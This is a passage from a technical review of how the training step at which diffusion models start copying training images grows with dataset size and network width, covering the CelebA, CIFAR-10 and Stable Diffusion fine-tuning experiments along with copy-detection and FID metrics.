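# How the onset of copying in diffusion models grows with the training set, and when to stop training

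## Diffusion models, copying and how each is measured

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, text or other data by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. When it trains on a finite set of examples, it first learns to produce good, new samples, and only later, if training continues, starts to produce near-exact copies of the examples. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) and *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) both report that the number of training steps before copies appear grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, while the number needed for good samples barely changes.

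Researchers usually call copying "memorization". It matters because the training examples may be private or under copyright, and researchers have extracted training images from released models. The letter n stands for the number of training examples. A training step is one update of the network's parameters, based on a small batch of examples, and τ is the number of steps. A pass (or epoch) is one presentation of the whole training set, so the number of passes is τ times the batch size, divided by n. Doubling n halves how often each example appears in the same number of steps.

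### Adding noise and removing it

Training begins by spoiling the data. In the version that Bonnaire and colleagues use, an example x becomes, at diffusion time t,

$$x(t) = e^{-t}x + \sqrt{\Delta_t}\,\xi, \qquad \Delta_t = 1 - e^{-2t},$$

where ξ is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every pixel. Diffusion time sets the noise level and has nothing to do with the training step τ. At t = 0.01 the image keeps 99 per cent of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. At t = 3 only 5 per cent of the image is left, under noise of almost unit size. (For text, the noise usually consists of masking characters or words, and the model learns to fill them in.)

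To generate something, a sampler starts from pure noise and runs this process backwards. At every noise level it needs the score,

$$s(x,t) = \nabla_x \log P_t(x),$$

where P_t is the probability density of the noisy data. The score is an arrow attached to each noisy image, and it points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable. Nobody can compute it directly for photographs, but an old identity makes it learnable. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, state it for noise of variance σ² added to a clean image x to give y: the score at y equals (E[x | y] − y)/σ². Take the average of all the clean images that could lie behind y, subtract y, and divide by the noise variance. A network that has learned to remove noise has therefore learned the score.

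The denoising loss puts this to work. For a network with parameters θ and training examples x₁ to xₙ, it is

$$L_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left\| \sqrt{\Delta_t}\, s_\theta(x_i(t),t) + \xi \right\|^2 .$$

The network receives a noisy image and must predict, up to sign and scale, the noise added to it. The loss is the mean squared error of this prediction, averaged over every possible noise ξ. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Learn, Then Memorize* that real training only approximates this average, by drawing fresh noise each time it visits an example, so after m passes the network has seen each example under m different noises.

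### What perfect training would produce

Suppose the network were flexible enough, and training long enough, to reach the minimum of this loss. Under squared error the best answer is always an average. If the noisy point x came from example i, the noise must have been (x − e^{-t}xᵢ)/√Δₜ, and the best answer weights each of these n candidates by how probable it is:

$$s_{\text{emp}}(x,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\frac{e^{-t}x_i - x}{\Delta_t}, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x - e^{-t}x_i\|^2/2\Delta_t}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x - e^{-t}x_j\|^2/2\Delta_t}} .$$

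This is the empirical score, the exact score of a density made of n equal Gaussian bumps, one centred on each (slightly shrunken) training example. As t goes to zero, the bumps narrow to points. A sampler that follows this score reverses the noising of the training set exactly, so it can only end on the training examples. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) ran a sampler using this formula instead of a network and got replicas of the training images.

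If the loss were averaged over the whole data distribution, its minimiser would be the population score, and sampling with that score would produce new draws from the distribution. Developers want the population score, but the loss they can compute is minimised by the empirical score. More data closes the gap between the two very slowly. Bonnaire and colleagues note that sampling with the empirical score avoids copying only if the training set size n grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. They also note that copying disappears at far smaller n in practice, so something must be keeping trained networks away from the minimum of the loss.

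### Two training points on a line

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through the smallest case, which fits on one line of algebra. The training set is −1 and +1, and the noise has variance σ², with no shrinking. The empirical score simplifies to

$$s_{\text{emp}}(x) = \frac{\tanh(x/\sigma^2) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The tanh term is the best guess at the clean point, and it always lies between −1 and +1.

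At high noise, σ = 10, the best guess for a noisy point at x = 0.5 is 0.005, almost the mean of the two training points, and the score is about −0.005, a weak push towards the centre. At σ = 0.1, the best guess for the same x is 1 to many decimal places, and the score is +50, a strong push towards the training point at +1. At x = −0.5 the score is −50, an equally strong push towards the other training point. The score pushes towards the centre when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1 the score near the centre pushes outwards, towards the training point on the same side. The same limits hold for any n. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, show that the optimal denoiser returns the mean of the whole training set at high noise and the nearest training example at low noise.

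Whether a model copies depends on the score it learns at low noise, where the empirical and population scores differ. Suppose the two points were drawn at random from a uniform distribution between −1 and +1. At σ = 10, the population score at x = 0.5 is about −0.005, the same as the empirical score, so there is nothing yet to copy. At σ = 0.1, the population score at x = 0.5 is practically zero because all nearby positions are equally likely, while the empirical score is 50.

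A network that fits the empirical score imperfectly can do better than one that fits it exactly. Chen replaces the score's jump at the centre with a gentler slope. For one setting of the slope, the score at x = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 drops from 50 to 12.5, and the sampler ends at 0.625, which is not in the training set. Points beyond 0.8 still end at +1. Chen also trained small two-layer networks with a penalty on large weights, and the scores they learned were close to this smoothed shape.

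### Overfitting onset and copying onset

The loss takes the least computation to monitor during training. The training loss uses the n training examples, and the test loss applies the same formula to examples held out from training. Both fall together early on. The overfitting onset is the step at which the test loss diverges from the training loss, usually by starting to rise. The copy fraction is the share of generated samples that a stated test classes as copies. The copying onset, τ_mem, is the step at which this fraction first rises above zero.

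Overfitting starts when the training and test losses split, whereas copying starts when samples become replicas of training data. Bonnaire and colleagues saw a consistent lag between the two at every n, because the network has to keep fitting the empirical score for some time after the losses split before it produces replicas. The literature often uses one symbol for both. Favero and colleagues mark τ_mem where the losses split, and Marion and Wu (2026) define it the same way in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, so both papers use the start of overfitting as a proxy for the start of copying. This is reasonable if the lag is steady, but the lag may not be steady. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, solve a model whose training loss nearly vanishes while its samples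 still need not be copies.

The noise level at which one measures the loss also matters. In image models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (standard photograph collections), Kaiser and Kollmann found that the gap between training and held-out error was concentrated at intermediate noise levels and fell sharply on either side. This is consistent with the two-point example, where "low" noise means low compared with the distance between training points. Once the noise is nearly gone, any denoiser does well on any image, seen or unseen. A loss curve measured at a single noise level, such as the t = 0.01 that Bonnaire and colleagues monitor, can therefore miss overfitting at other levels.

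### Tests for copies

The standard test compares distances. For a generated image x, find the closest training image a₁ and the second closest a₂, measuring pixel by pixel, and call x a copy if

$$\frac{\|x - a_1\|}{\|x - a_2\|} < \frac{1}{3}.$$

A generated image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than 1/3 of its distance to the second nearest. For example, an image at distances 2 and 10 has a ratio of 0.2 and counts as a copy, while one at distances 6 and 10 has a ratio of 0.6 and does not. The criterion comes from a 2023 workshop paper by Yoon, Choi and colleagues, *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*. The cut-off of 1/3 is empirical, and Gu and colleagues adopted it because it matches what people see as a copy.

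Using a ratio keeps plain images, which lie close to everything, from being counted as copies merely because they are plain. But the test can miss real copies. If the training set holds two near-identical versions of a picture, a replica of one is also close to the other, so the ratio can rise towards 1 and the copy goes uncounted. The test can also miss a mirrored, cropped or recoloured replica, which can be far from its original in pixels. Gu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by switching off data augmentation, the practice of training on altered versions of each image. How strongly a copy fraction of zero rules out copying depends on the number of samples. If none of 10,000 samples is a copy, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

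A second test compares images in a learned feature space. It uses SSCD, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). Its developers at Meta trained it to give edited versions of the same picture similar lists. Marion and Wu count a sample as a copy when its cosine similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6 (1 would mean that the two lists point in the same direction). This test catches edited copies that the pixel test misses. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large text-to-image dataset, used SSCD to remove another 5.22 million images, duplicates that a simpler fingerprint had missed because of flips, large crops or colour shifts. However, SSCD also gave similarities as high as 0.92 to different images built on a shared template in that project, so a threshold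 of 0.6 will sometimes flag a shared layout as a copy.

Both tests look at whole images, but copying can begin with parts of them. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar reproduced fragments of those strings increasingly often before producing any complete copy. A model may therefore already be reproducing parts of its training data before a whole-example test detects any copying.

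### FID, the measure of quality

None of this measures whether the samples are any good. For that, most papers report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and records 2,048 features per image. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the features, r for real and g for generated,

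$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The generalization time, τ_gen, is the training step by which samples reach good quality. Researchers often take it to be the step where FID, for which lower is better, stops falling. The safe window runs from τ_gen to τ_mem, the step when copying begins. Within this window, samples are good and the copy fraction is zero.

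FID is a rough guide to image quality. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants on the output of 41 generative models. No existing metric closely matched the human judgements, and FID ranked diffusion models below other models whose images people more easily identified as fake. This is partly due to Inception-v3. On portraits, the regions that most affected the distance were mostly outside the face.

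FID is nearly useless for detecting copying, because a model that replays a large and varied training set matches the real distribution very well. Gu and colleagues found FID near its best in models that were copying a large share of their data. Computing FID separately against training and test images does not help either. Marion and Wu explain that the two sets come from the same distribution and lie close together, so generated images are about equally far from both, whether they are new or copied. FID does react to copying in one setup, where Favero and colleagues train on a subset of CIFAR-10 and compute FID against the entire dataset. A model that has started reproducing its subset then scores worse because its images are less varied.

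### The capacity explanation

The first explanation for why trained diffusion models do not copy, even though the loss rewards it, came in 2023 and was that they lack the capacity. Yoon and colleagues described a diffusion model as generalizing exactly when it fails to memorize. By contrast, networks that predict labels can fit every training label, including the noisy ones, and still predict well on new cases.

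Gu and colleagues measured this by training EDM, a leading image diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and finding the largest subset size, n, at which at least 90 per cent of samples were copies. This threshold was about 1,000 for the standard 32×32 images and a base width of 128 channels. Widening the network to 320 channels raised it to about 5,000. Shrinking the images to 8×8 pixels raised it to about 8,000, as one would expect if smaller images take less room to store. Adding layers raised the threshold at first and then lowered it. More surprisingly, attaching random labels to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images raised the copy fraction from zero to more than 65 per cent, so copying does not depend only on the number of images.

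Kadkhodaie and colleagues varied the training set size n more widely, from one face to 100,000, using one network design. With up to 100 faces, the networks reproduced their training images. At 1,000, the samples resembled training images with distortions, and at 100,000, the error on training and test images was the same at every noise level. Here too, the ratio of capacity to data seemed to determine whether the networks copied.

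Capacity is surely part of the reason models copy small training sets more than large ones. In one comparison, Gu and colleagues gave every subset the same number of passes, so the full 50,000 images received 25 times as many training steps as the subset of 2,000. Of these two, only the model trained on 2,000 images produced copies, which makes a shortage of steps a poor explanation for the lack of copying from the full set. But training length also seems to matter. In the same paper, the copy fraction rose with the number of passes, and reaching 90 per cent copies from 1,000 images took up to 40,000 passes, ten times the usual length.

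Most of these comparisons come from the end of a run, when a network that lacks the capacity to copy its training set looks the same as one that has not yet had time to. Further training, however long, will produce copies only in the second case. Telling the two apart requires tracking the copy fraction throughout the run. The capacity studies left open at which training step copying starts and how far that step moves as n grows.

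## Face images: copying begins after about 300 steps per training image

A paper by Bonnaire and colleagues won one of the four best-paper awards at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They trained the same network on very different numbers of face photographs, and tracked the copy fraction through very long runs to find the step at which each run began to copy.

### The training runs

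The faces come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Bonnaire and colleagues cropped each one to 32 by 32 pixels and removed the colour to speed up training, so each image is 1,024 numbers. Their training sets ranged from n = 128 to n = 32,768 faces. They added no mirrored or shifted versions, so they knew exactly which images each network had seen.

The network is a U-Net, the usual design for image diffusion, which processes an image at several resolutions (here three) and combines the results. Its base width W is the number of feature maps it computes at the finest resolution. The main comparison used W = 32, which gives about 4 million parameters. One network handled every noise level and received the level as an extra input.

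Bonnaire and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, in which each step follows a running average of recent gradients. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 throughout, and each batch held 512 images, or the whole training set if n was smaller. Most developers of diffusion models use Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Bonnaire and colleagues avoided it because training times are easier to compare when the step size is fixed. They also did not use the common practice of averaging a network's parameters over many steps, which would have mixed early and late versions of the network.

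Every run lasted at least 2 million steps, which typically took 50 hours on two H100 graphics processors, and the longest, for n = 32,768, lasted 11 million. At 40 points in each run, the researchers generated 10,000 samples, computed FID against 10,000 held-out faces, and applied the distance test for copies with its cut-off of 1/3. Changing the cut-off to 1/4 or 1/2 did not change how the onset of copying scaled with n.

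### Good samples by 100,000 steps, copies much later

FID fell quickly and reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps for every n. This number of steps is τ_gen for the 4-million-parameter network. The copy fraction started at zero in every run and began to climb at a step that depended strongly on n.

To compare the runs, Bonnaire and colleagues divided each run's copy fraction by its final value and plotted it against τ/n, the number of steps per training image. The curves fell on top of one another, and all of them rose at around τ/n = 300. In other words,

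$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n .$$

The final share of copies also varied with n, and dividing by the final value removes that difference. The match between the curves therefore concerns only when copying begins, not how much a network eventually copies.

The run with n = 1,024 gives a feel for the two phases. The formula puts its copying onset at about 307,000 steps. At 190,000 steps none of the 10,000 samples was a copy, and FID was 35.1. By 1.62 million steps, more than five times the predicted onset, Bonnaire and colleagues report that 47.2 per cent of the samples were copies. (The label on their own picture of this checkpoint gives 34.1 per cent, and they do not explain the difference. Either way, at least a third of the output was replicas.)

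The same label gives an FID of 19.1 for the copying checkpoint, much better than 35.1. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of FID as flat after the first 100,000 steps. If the labels are right, anyone choosing between these two checkpoints by FID alone would pick the one that copies.

The arithmetic for other training sets, taking τ_gen as 100,000 steps, is simple:

| Training images (n) | Predicted copying onset (steps) | Onset as a multiple of τ_gen |
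|---|---|---|
| 128 | 38,000 | 0.4 |
| 256 | 77,000 | 0.8 |
| 512 | 154,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 307,000 | 3.1 |
| 4,096 | 1.2 million | 12 |
| 8,192 | 2.5 million | 25 |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million | 98 |

Copying begins just as the samples become good when 300n = 100,000, at n of about 330. With fewer images, copying begins while the samples are still improving, so no stopping point gives the best samples without copies. With 128 faces, for example, copying begins at around 38,000 steps. Above 330, each extra training image adds about 300 steps between the point where the samples become good and the point where copying begins. At n = 32,768 and the typical speed of these runs, the samples would be good after two and a half hours and copying would begin after about ten days, so hardly anyone would reach it by accident.

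The evidence is weaker for the largest training sets in the table. The copy fractions come from runs of one to four million steps, but at 300 steps per image, copying 16,384 faces would begin only after 4.9 million. The direct evidence on copying therefore stops below about n = 13,000, and beyond that the evidence for proportionality comes from the training and test losses. At n = 32,768, the formula gives 9.8 million steps for the start of copying, and overfitting should begin earlier, but the two losses were still close together after 11 million steps. Bonnaire and colleagues note that the gap between the losses shrinks as n grows. A set of 32,768 faces may be near the limit of what this network can copy.

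With a batch of 512, 300 steps per image amounts to about 154,000 passes through the training set, for any n above 512. But a fixed number of repetitions per image does not explain when copying starts, because the onset also grew in proportion to n when every step used the whole training set. In that case, all the networks had seen each of their images equally often at any given step.

### Why the losses split before copies appear

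Bonnaire and colleagues also plotted the training and test losses against τ/n, and the curves for different n again lined up. The overfitting onset is therefore proportional to n, like the copying onset. So the number of steps between the two onsets also grows with n, while their ratio stays the same.

The losses start to differ as soon as the learned score is slightly biased towards the training faces, but a sample counts as a copy only when that bias moves it most of the way to one of those faces.

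A rough calculation shows how far. Suppose that a new sample and its two nearest training images are all equally far from one another, as random points in a space of many dimensions roughly are. Now move the sample a fraction λ of the way towards one of the two images. The ratio of its distances to them becomes

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{1-\lambda+\lambda^2}},$$

which drops below 1/3 only when λ passes 0.70. If overfitting has pulled every sample halfway to a training image, the ratio is 0.58 and the copy fraction is still zero, although the loss curves would have split long before.

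This makes a rising test loss a useful early warning. Between the overfitting onset and the copying onset, the network's score already depends on its particular training images, but the distance test does not detect this. A copy fraction of zero is therefore weaker evidence late in the safe window than early in it.

### Wider networks learn sooner and copy sooner

The number of parameters matters too. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets with base widths of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64, which have 0.26, 1, 4, 9 and 16 million parameters (the count grows roughly as the square of the width). Wider networks reached good FID in fewer steps, and they also began to copy in fewer steps. When the team multiplied the training step by W, the FID curves for different widths lined up, with the best FID at around Wτ = 3 million. The copy curves lined up against Wτ/n. With the 300 steps per image measured at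 W = 32, this gives

$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \approx \frac{3\times 10^{6}}{W}, \qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{9{,}600\,n}{W}.$$

Doubling the network's width halves both the number of steps it needs to produce good samples and the number of steps per training image before it starts to copy. A network of width 64 should produce good samples after about 47,000 steps and start to copy after 150 steps per image. A network of width 16 should produce good samples after about 190,000 steps and start to copy after 600 steps per image.

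W cancels in the ratio of the two times, so copying starts at n/312 times τ_gen for any width. The smallest training set with a safe window is therefore about 310 images whether the network has 1 million parameters or 16 million, close to the 330 calculated from the rounder numbers above. Bonnaire and colleagues find that the ratio is independent of width only for widths above 8, so the smallest network is an exception.

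A developer who stops training when the samples cease to improve loses nothing by moving to a wider network, because copying still begins at the same multiple of τ_gen. But keeping the old number of steps may lead to copying. With n = 1,024, the checkpoint at 190,000 steps was free of copies at width 32. At width 64, the formula puts the onset of copying at about 154,000 steps, so the same training schedule would end after it.

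Marion and Wu report the same trend on CIFAR-10, where larger models begin to copy sooner and more data delays copying. In the artificial-grammar experiments of *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, a network of width 4,096 was producing more than 95 per cent copies within 4,000 passes, while one of width 256 had barely reached 10 per cent after 100,000. The period in which networks produced valid new samples before copies also became shorter as width increased. These results agree with the formulas for faces on the number of steps, but they do not settle whether the ratio of the two times stays constant outside CelebA.

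### A map of dataset size against network size

Bonnaire and colleagues combined these results in a phase diagram, with the number of training images n on one axis and the number of parameters p on the other. To draw the first boundary, they took each network at its own τ_gen and found the smallest n for which the copy fraction was still zero. Below that boundary, copying has already begun by the time the samples are good. They redrew the boundary at 3τ_gen and 8τ_gen, and it moved to larger n each time because longer training lets a network copy larger sets. By the n/W formula, the three boundaries should be near 310, 940 and 2,500 images.

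The boundary cannot move up forever. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only so complicated a function, and the empirical score becomes more complicated with every training image. Bonnaire and colleagues write n*(p) for the number of training images above which a network with p parameters cannot copy however long it trains. Combining this ceiling with the n/W formula, the smallest training set that is free of copies after τ steps is roughly

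$$n_{\min}(\tau) \approx \min\left(\frac{W\tau}{9{,}600},\; n^*(p)\right).$$

Small networks have a low ceiling that training soon reaches, while the first term applies for much longer in large networks. This fits the measured boundaries, which levelled off at larger p as training time increased.

The results define three regions. When n is below about 310, a network starts copying before it can produce good images. When n is above n*(p), the network is too small to copy, however long it trains. In the wide region between these values, the network can copy and will if training continues, but it produces good new images if training stops in time. Bonnaire and colleagues call the protection against copying in this middle region "dynamical regularization", because it comes from the course of training, and the protection above n*(p) "architectural".

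The capacity explanation of 2023 therefore survives, but it explains less than it seemed to. The 90-per-cent threshold that Gu and colleagues measured is related to n*(p), which marks where copies disappear altogether. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) finds the same dependence on network size, with larger U-Nets able to copy larger training sets, for both CIFAR-10 and LSUN-Church, a set of church photographs. But a network that could copy 1,024 faces produces no copies after 190,000 steps because it has not yet trained for long enough, and these thresholds do not account for that.

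The position of n*(p) is the least certain part of the map. Because training can't continue forever, Bonnaire and colleagues estimated it from where the boundary had stopped moving, which they judged had happened by 2 million steps. But by their n/W formula, a network of width 32 can start copying within 2 million steps only if its training set has at most about 6,700 images, and a network of width 16 only if it has at most about 3,300. If a run on 10,000 faces has produced no copies by then, the network may lack the capacity, or it may need another million steps. They also mention training some models on large training sets for longer because copying appeared only later. An estimate of n*(p) well below those limits would reflect a true lack of capacity, but one close to them could be due to when training ended.

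### The same pattern in data with a known distribution

We don't know the true distribution of faces, so we can't compare a model's output with it directly and have to use FID instead. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on data with a known distribution, for which the population score has an exact formula. Each example is a list of eight numbers drawn from one of two Gaussians with unit variance in every direction, one centred where all eight numbers equal 1 and the other where they all equal −1. The network was fully connected, with layers of width 128 and 102,024 parameters in total. Every training step used the whole training set, with n between 128 and 4,096.

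In place of FID they could estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution P_θ that the network generates and the true distribution P₀,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\theta}\left[\log P_\theta(x) - \log P_0(x)\right],$$

which is zero only if the two are the same. The second term is easy, since P₀ is known and one can average over 10,000 generated samples. The first is harder, because a diffusion model provides a score and no density. They recovered it by adding up an expression in the score over all the noise levels, which works as long as the learned score is accurate.

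The divergence fell almost to zero on a timescale that did not depend on n, while the copy fraction stayed at zero. Both later began to rise at a training step proportional to n. These copies are unlikely to be false alarms, because in eight dimensions a new sample passes the 1/3 test by chance only about once in 3⁸ (6,561) tries if the training points around it are spread evenly.

In this experiment, the rise in the Kullback–Leibler divergence shows that the generated distribution got worse once copying began. The face experiment could not show this, because FID could have missed it. Unlike FID, the divergence compares the whole distributions, so it increases when a network concentrates its samples on n points.

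Only part of the width result carried over. With n = 2,048 and widths of 64, 128 and 256, the copying onset was again proportional to 1/W, but Bonnaire and colleagues call their results on how τ_gen depends on width inconclusive. Two very different kinds of data therefore support the n/W law for copying, while only the face images support the claim that width leaves the ratio of τ_mem to τ_gen unchanged.

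Bonnaire and colleagues also trained a version that generates from whichever of the two clouds the user requests, using classifier-free guidance, which many image generators use to follow prompts. For n = 256, 512 and 1,024, the copy curves again lined up when plotted against τ/n. Choosing between two clouds is much simpler than following a text prompt. With richer data, they point out, a network might already be copying some classes while still producing new examples of others.

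### How far the numbers carry

The proportionality between τ_mem and n seems much more robust than the figure of 300 steps per image, which was measured using a U-Net of width 32 trained on small grey faces with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01. Changing the width changes this figure. With Adam, the model produced both good samples and copies after far fewer steps, though the onset of copying remained proportional to n. To predict when their own model will start to copy, a developer has to measure the number of steps per image for their own set-up.

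The experiments are also small. A 32-by-32 grey image has 1,024 values, while a 512-by-512 colour image has nearly 800,000. The largest network had 16 million parameters, and Bonnaire and colleagues say they need a wider range of sizes to complete the map. The error bars come from repeating the evaluation with five test sets and five draws of noise, so they do not show how much retraining the same network from a different random start would move the onset. The whole face study used 18 trained models to cover all its combinations of n and W.

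Researchers have extracted training images from large released models. Bonnaire and colleagues think that models with large and varied training sets probably stay out of the copying phase as a whole, but they acknowledge that some industrial models copied part of their data. A single copying onset for a whole training set cannot account for this partial copying, because it treats all images alike, and some may be much easier to copy than others.

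An independent test with a different architecture gives some reassurance about the dependence on n. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion transformers, which use the attention-based design of language models, on binary images of 36 pixels. Each image consists of groups of G pixels, and every group must contain an even number of pixels of one kind. They could therefore check exactly whether a sample obeyed the rule and whether it was in the training set. Taking the copying onset as the step at which copies exceed 10 per cent, they found

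$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 35\,n^{1.14},$$

which means that doubling n multiplies the onset by about 2.2, slightly more than proportional. At n = 1,024 the formula gives around 92 steps per training image, and at n = 4,096 around 112. Larger models again both learned the rule and began to copy sooner.

Their experiments also suggest that the minimum of about 330 images will not hold for other kinds of data. The time the transformers took to learn the rule rose roughly tenfold with each added pixel per group, from about 1,000 steps for groups of two to 100,000 for groups of four, while the copying onset hardly changed. For groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 examples began copying first and did not learn the rule, while those trained on 4,096 or more did learn it. The amount of data needed for a safe window therefore depends on how hard the data is to learn, and small grey faces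 may be a fairly easy case.

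## CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion and text

The face experiments used small networks, greyscale images and an optimizer that few diffusion model developers use. Favero and colleagues independently found the same proportionality at about the same time, in models closer to those people use: an image model with half a billion parameters, a released text-to-image model and a model that generates text. Their τ_mem measures when overfitting begins, as a proxy for when copying begins.

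### Half a billion parameters on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net with a base width of 256 channels on subsets of n = 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 images. They used Adam and batches of 128 for 262,144 steps, and repeated every run three times. Even the largest subset holds about 50 million pixel values, and the network had roughly ten parameters for each. A lack of capacity to memorise the images is therefore not a plausible reason for it to produce new ones.

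Both losses fell together until a step that grew roughly in proportion to n, then diverged. After that, the fraction of copied samples rose. Favero and colleagues measured this fraction on 32,768 samples per checkpoint, using the usual distance test. By the end of training every model was copying, at rates ranging from 100 per cent for the smaller subsets to 1 per cent for the largest.

That range is less surprising when measured in steps per training image. The full run amounts to 128 steps per image at n = 2,048 but only 16 at n = 16,384, so the run on the largest training set ended soon after it began to copy. Copying in this set-up therefore starts before 16 steps per image, against 300 for the faces, and a developer who applied the figure of 300 to this model would stop at least 18 times too late. Width probably explains much of the difference, since the formula from the face experiments,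 9,600/W, gives about 38 steps per image at 256 channels. Adam, which also made copying start earlier on faces, may explain some of the rest.

For the largest subset, Favero and colleagues also tracked FID, which fell to 5.4 at about the overfitting onset and then rose. The copy rate at the checkpoint with the lowest FID was 0 per cent. If that means none of 32,768 samples was a copy, the true rate was below about 1 in 11,000, at 95 per cent confidence. FID could detect the later copying because it was computed against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, only 27 per cent of which were in the training subset.

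On faces, FID levelled off long before copying began. On CIFAR-10 it was still improving when the losses split, so stopping well before the split would make the samples somewhat worse. The CIFAR-10 runs support the part of the finding that concerns τ_mem, but they don't test whether the time needed for good samples is independent of n, because the FID curve covers only one training set size.

### Fitting the slope

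To put a number on the onset, Favero and colleagues subtracted the training loss from the held-out loss and took the first step at which the gap exceeded a fixed threshold. They then fitted

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \propto n^{\beta}$$

and found β close to 1 for several choices of threshold.

A fixed threshold could bias this slope upwards. Bonnaire and colleagues noticed that the gap between the losses shrinks as n grows, and a smaller gap takes longer to reach the threshold, even if the losses start to separate at a step exactly proportional to n. The agreement between thresholds suggests that the bias is small, though plotting the copy fraction alone would avoid the problem.

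A better test of the line is whether it can predict an onset it was not fitted to. Favero and colleagues refitted it using only training sets of up to 2,048 images, including some smaller than the four above, and predicted the onset at n = 16,384 to within 12 per cent of the measured value. If the line was exact at 2,048, an error of 12 per cent after an eightfold increase in n means that the exponent was off by only about 0.05. A developer could therefore train on a few small subsets, which takes far fewer steps, and estimate when a larger run will start to overfit. Favero and colleagues do not say whether their prediction was early or late, which matters to anyone who plans to stop training exactly at the predicted onset.

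Marion and Wu also found a linear onset in separate CIFAR-10 runs.

### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model with openly released parameters. It adds and removes noise in a compressed version of each image, and a second network, the autoencoder, turns the result back into pixels. Its developers trained it on billions of captioned web images from the LAION collection. With n in the billions, the proportional law predicts that the copying onset for the collection as a whole would come long after any training run ends.

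Fine-tuning changes that. Someone who wants images in the style of one illustrator, or of one company's products, takes the released model and trains it further on a few hundred or a few thousand pictures. The n that matters for those pictures is then the size of the small set. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on subsets of Imagenette, a small collection of photographs in ten classes, and measured the share of copies:

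| Fine-tuning images (n) | Copies, plain captions | Copies, captions by class |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21.95% | 46.89% |
| 500 | 20.63% | 38.79% |
| 800 | 7.30% | 20.46% |
| 1,000 | 2.85% | 10.67% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.21% |

Pre-training on billions of images did not prevent copying of the 400 images. Gu and colleagues found less copying with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by freezing the original network and training a small number of added parameters. These figures measure how strongly copying depends on n, but not when it began.

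Favero and colleagues fine-tuned the main network of Stable Diffusion v2.1 on 8,192 captioned images from LAION-10k, a subset of LAION, and kept the text encoder and the autoencoder fixed. They trained at 256 by 256 pixels for 262,144 steps with batches of 16. The two losses fell together and then diverged, as on CIFAR-10. To measure copying, they used the copy-detection network SSCD to compare 200 generated images from each of two checkpoints with their nearest training images. At 8,192 steps, or 16 passes, the generated images were about as similar to their nearest training images as LAION-10k images are to one another. By the end of training, after 512 passes, the similarity had doubled, and some outputs were clearly replicas.

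This experiment confirms the order of events, but it is weak evidence for proportionality. Favero and colleagues write in a caption that they fine-tuned on different subsets and that the onset is linear in n. However, their account of the experiment gives only one size, 8,192 images, which is not enough to test how the onset changes with n, and they report no exponent. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), describes the same experiment, also at only that size.

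*Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) adds a second training set size, though with a coarser measure. It reports that Stable Diffusion v2.1 fine-tuned on LAION-10k gave close copies for a large share of the training captions, while a version fine-tuned on 100,000 LAION images often reproduced only their style. More data reduced copying, as the law predicts, but these two results can't be used to estimate the slope because they don't include onset times.

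Another problem with all the LAION experiments is that the fine-tuning images come from Stable Diffusion's original training data, an issue *Memory Triggers* (2023) raises about earlier work of this kind. The model may already have learned something from these images, so the number of fine-tuning steps may understate how much it has trained on them. The held-out images may have been in the original data too, which would make the split between the losses harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on private pictures is different because the model has never been trained on them. Imagenette is closer to that case.

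### Text with hidden characters

Gaussian noise makes little sense for letters, so text models usually hide characters instead. In the model that Favero and colleagues used, MD4, each character still visible at noising step t turns into a mask symbol with probability β_t. The chance that a character is still visible after t steps is

$$(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t),$$

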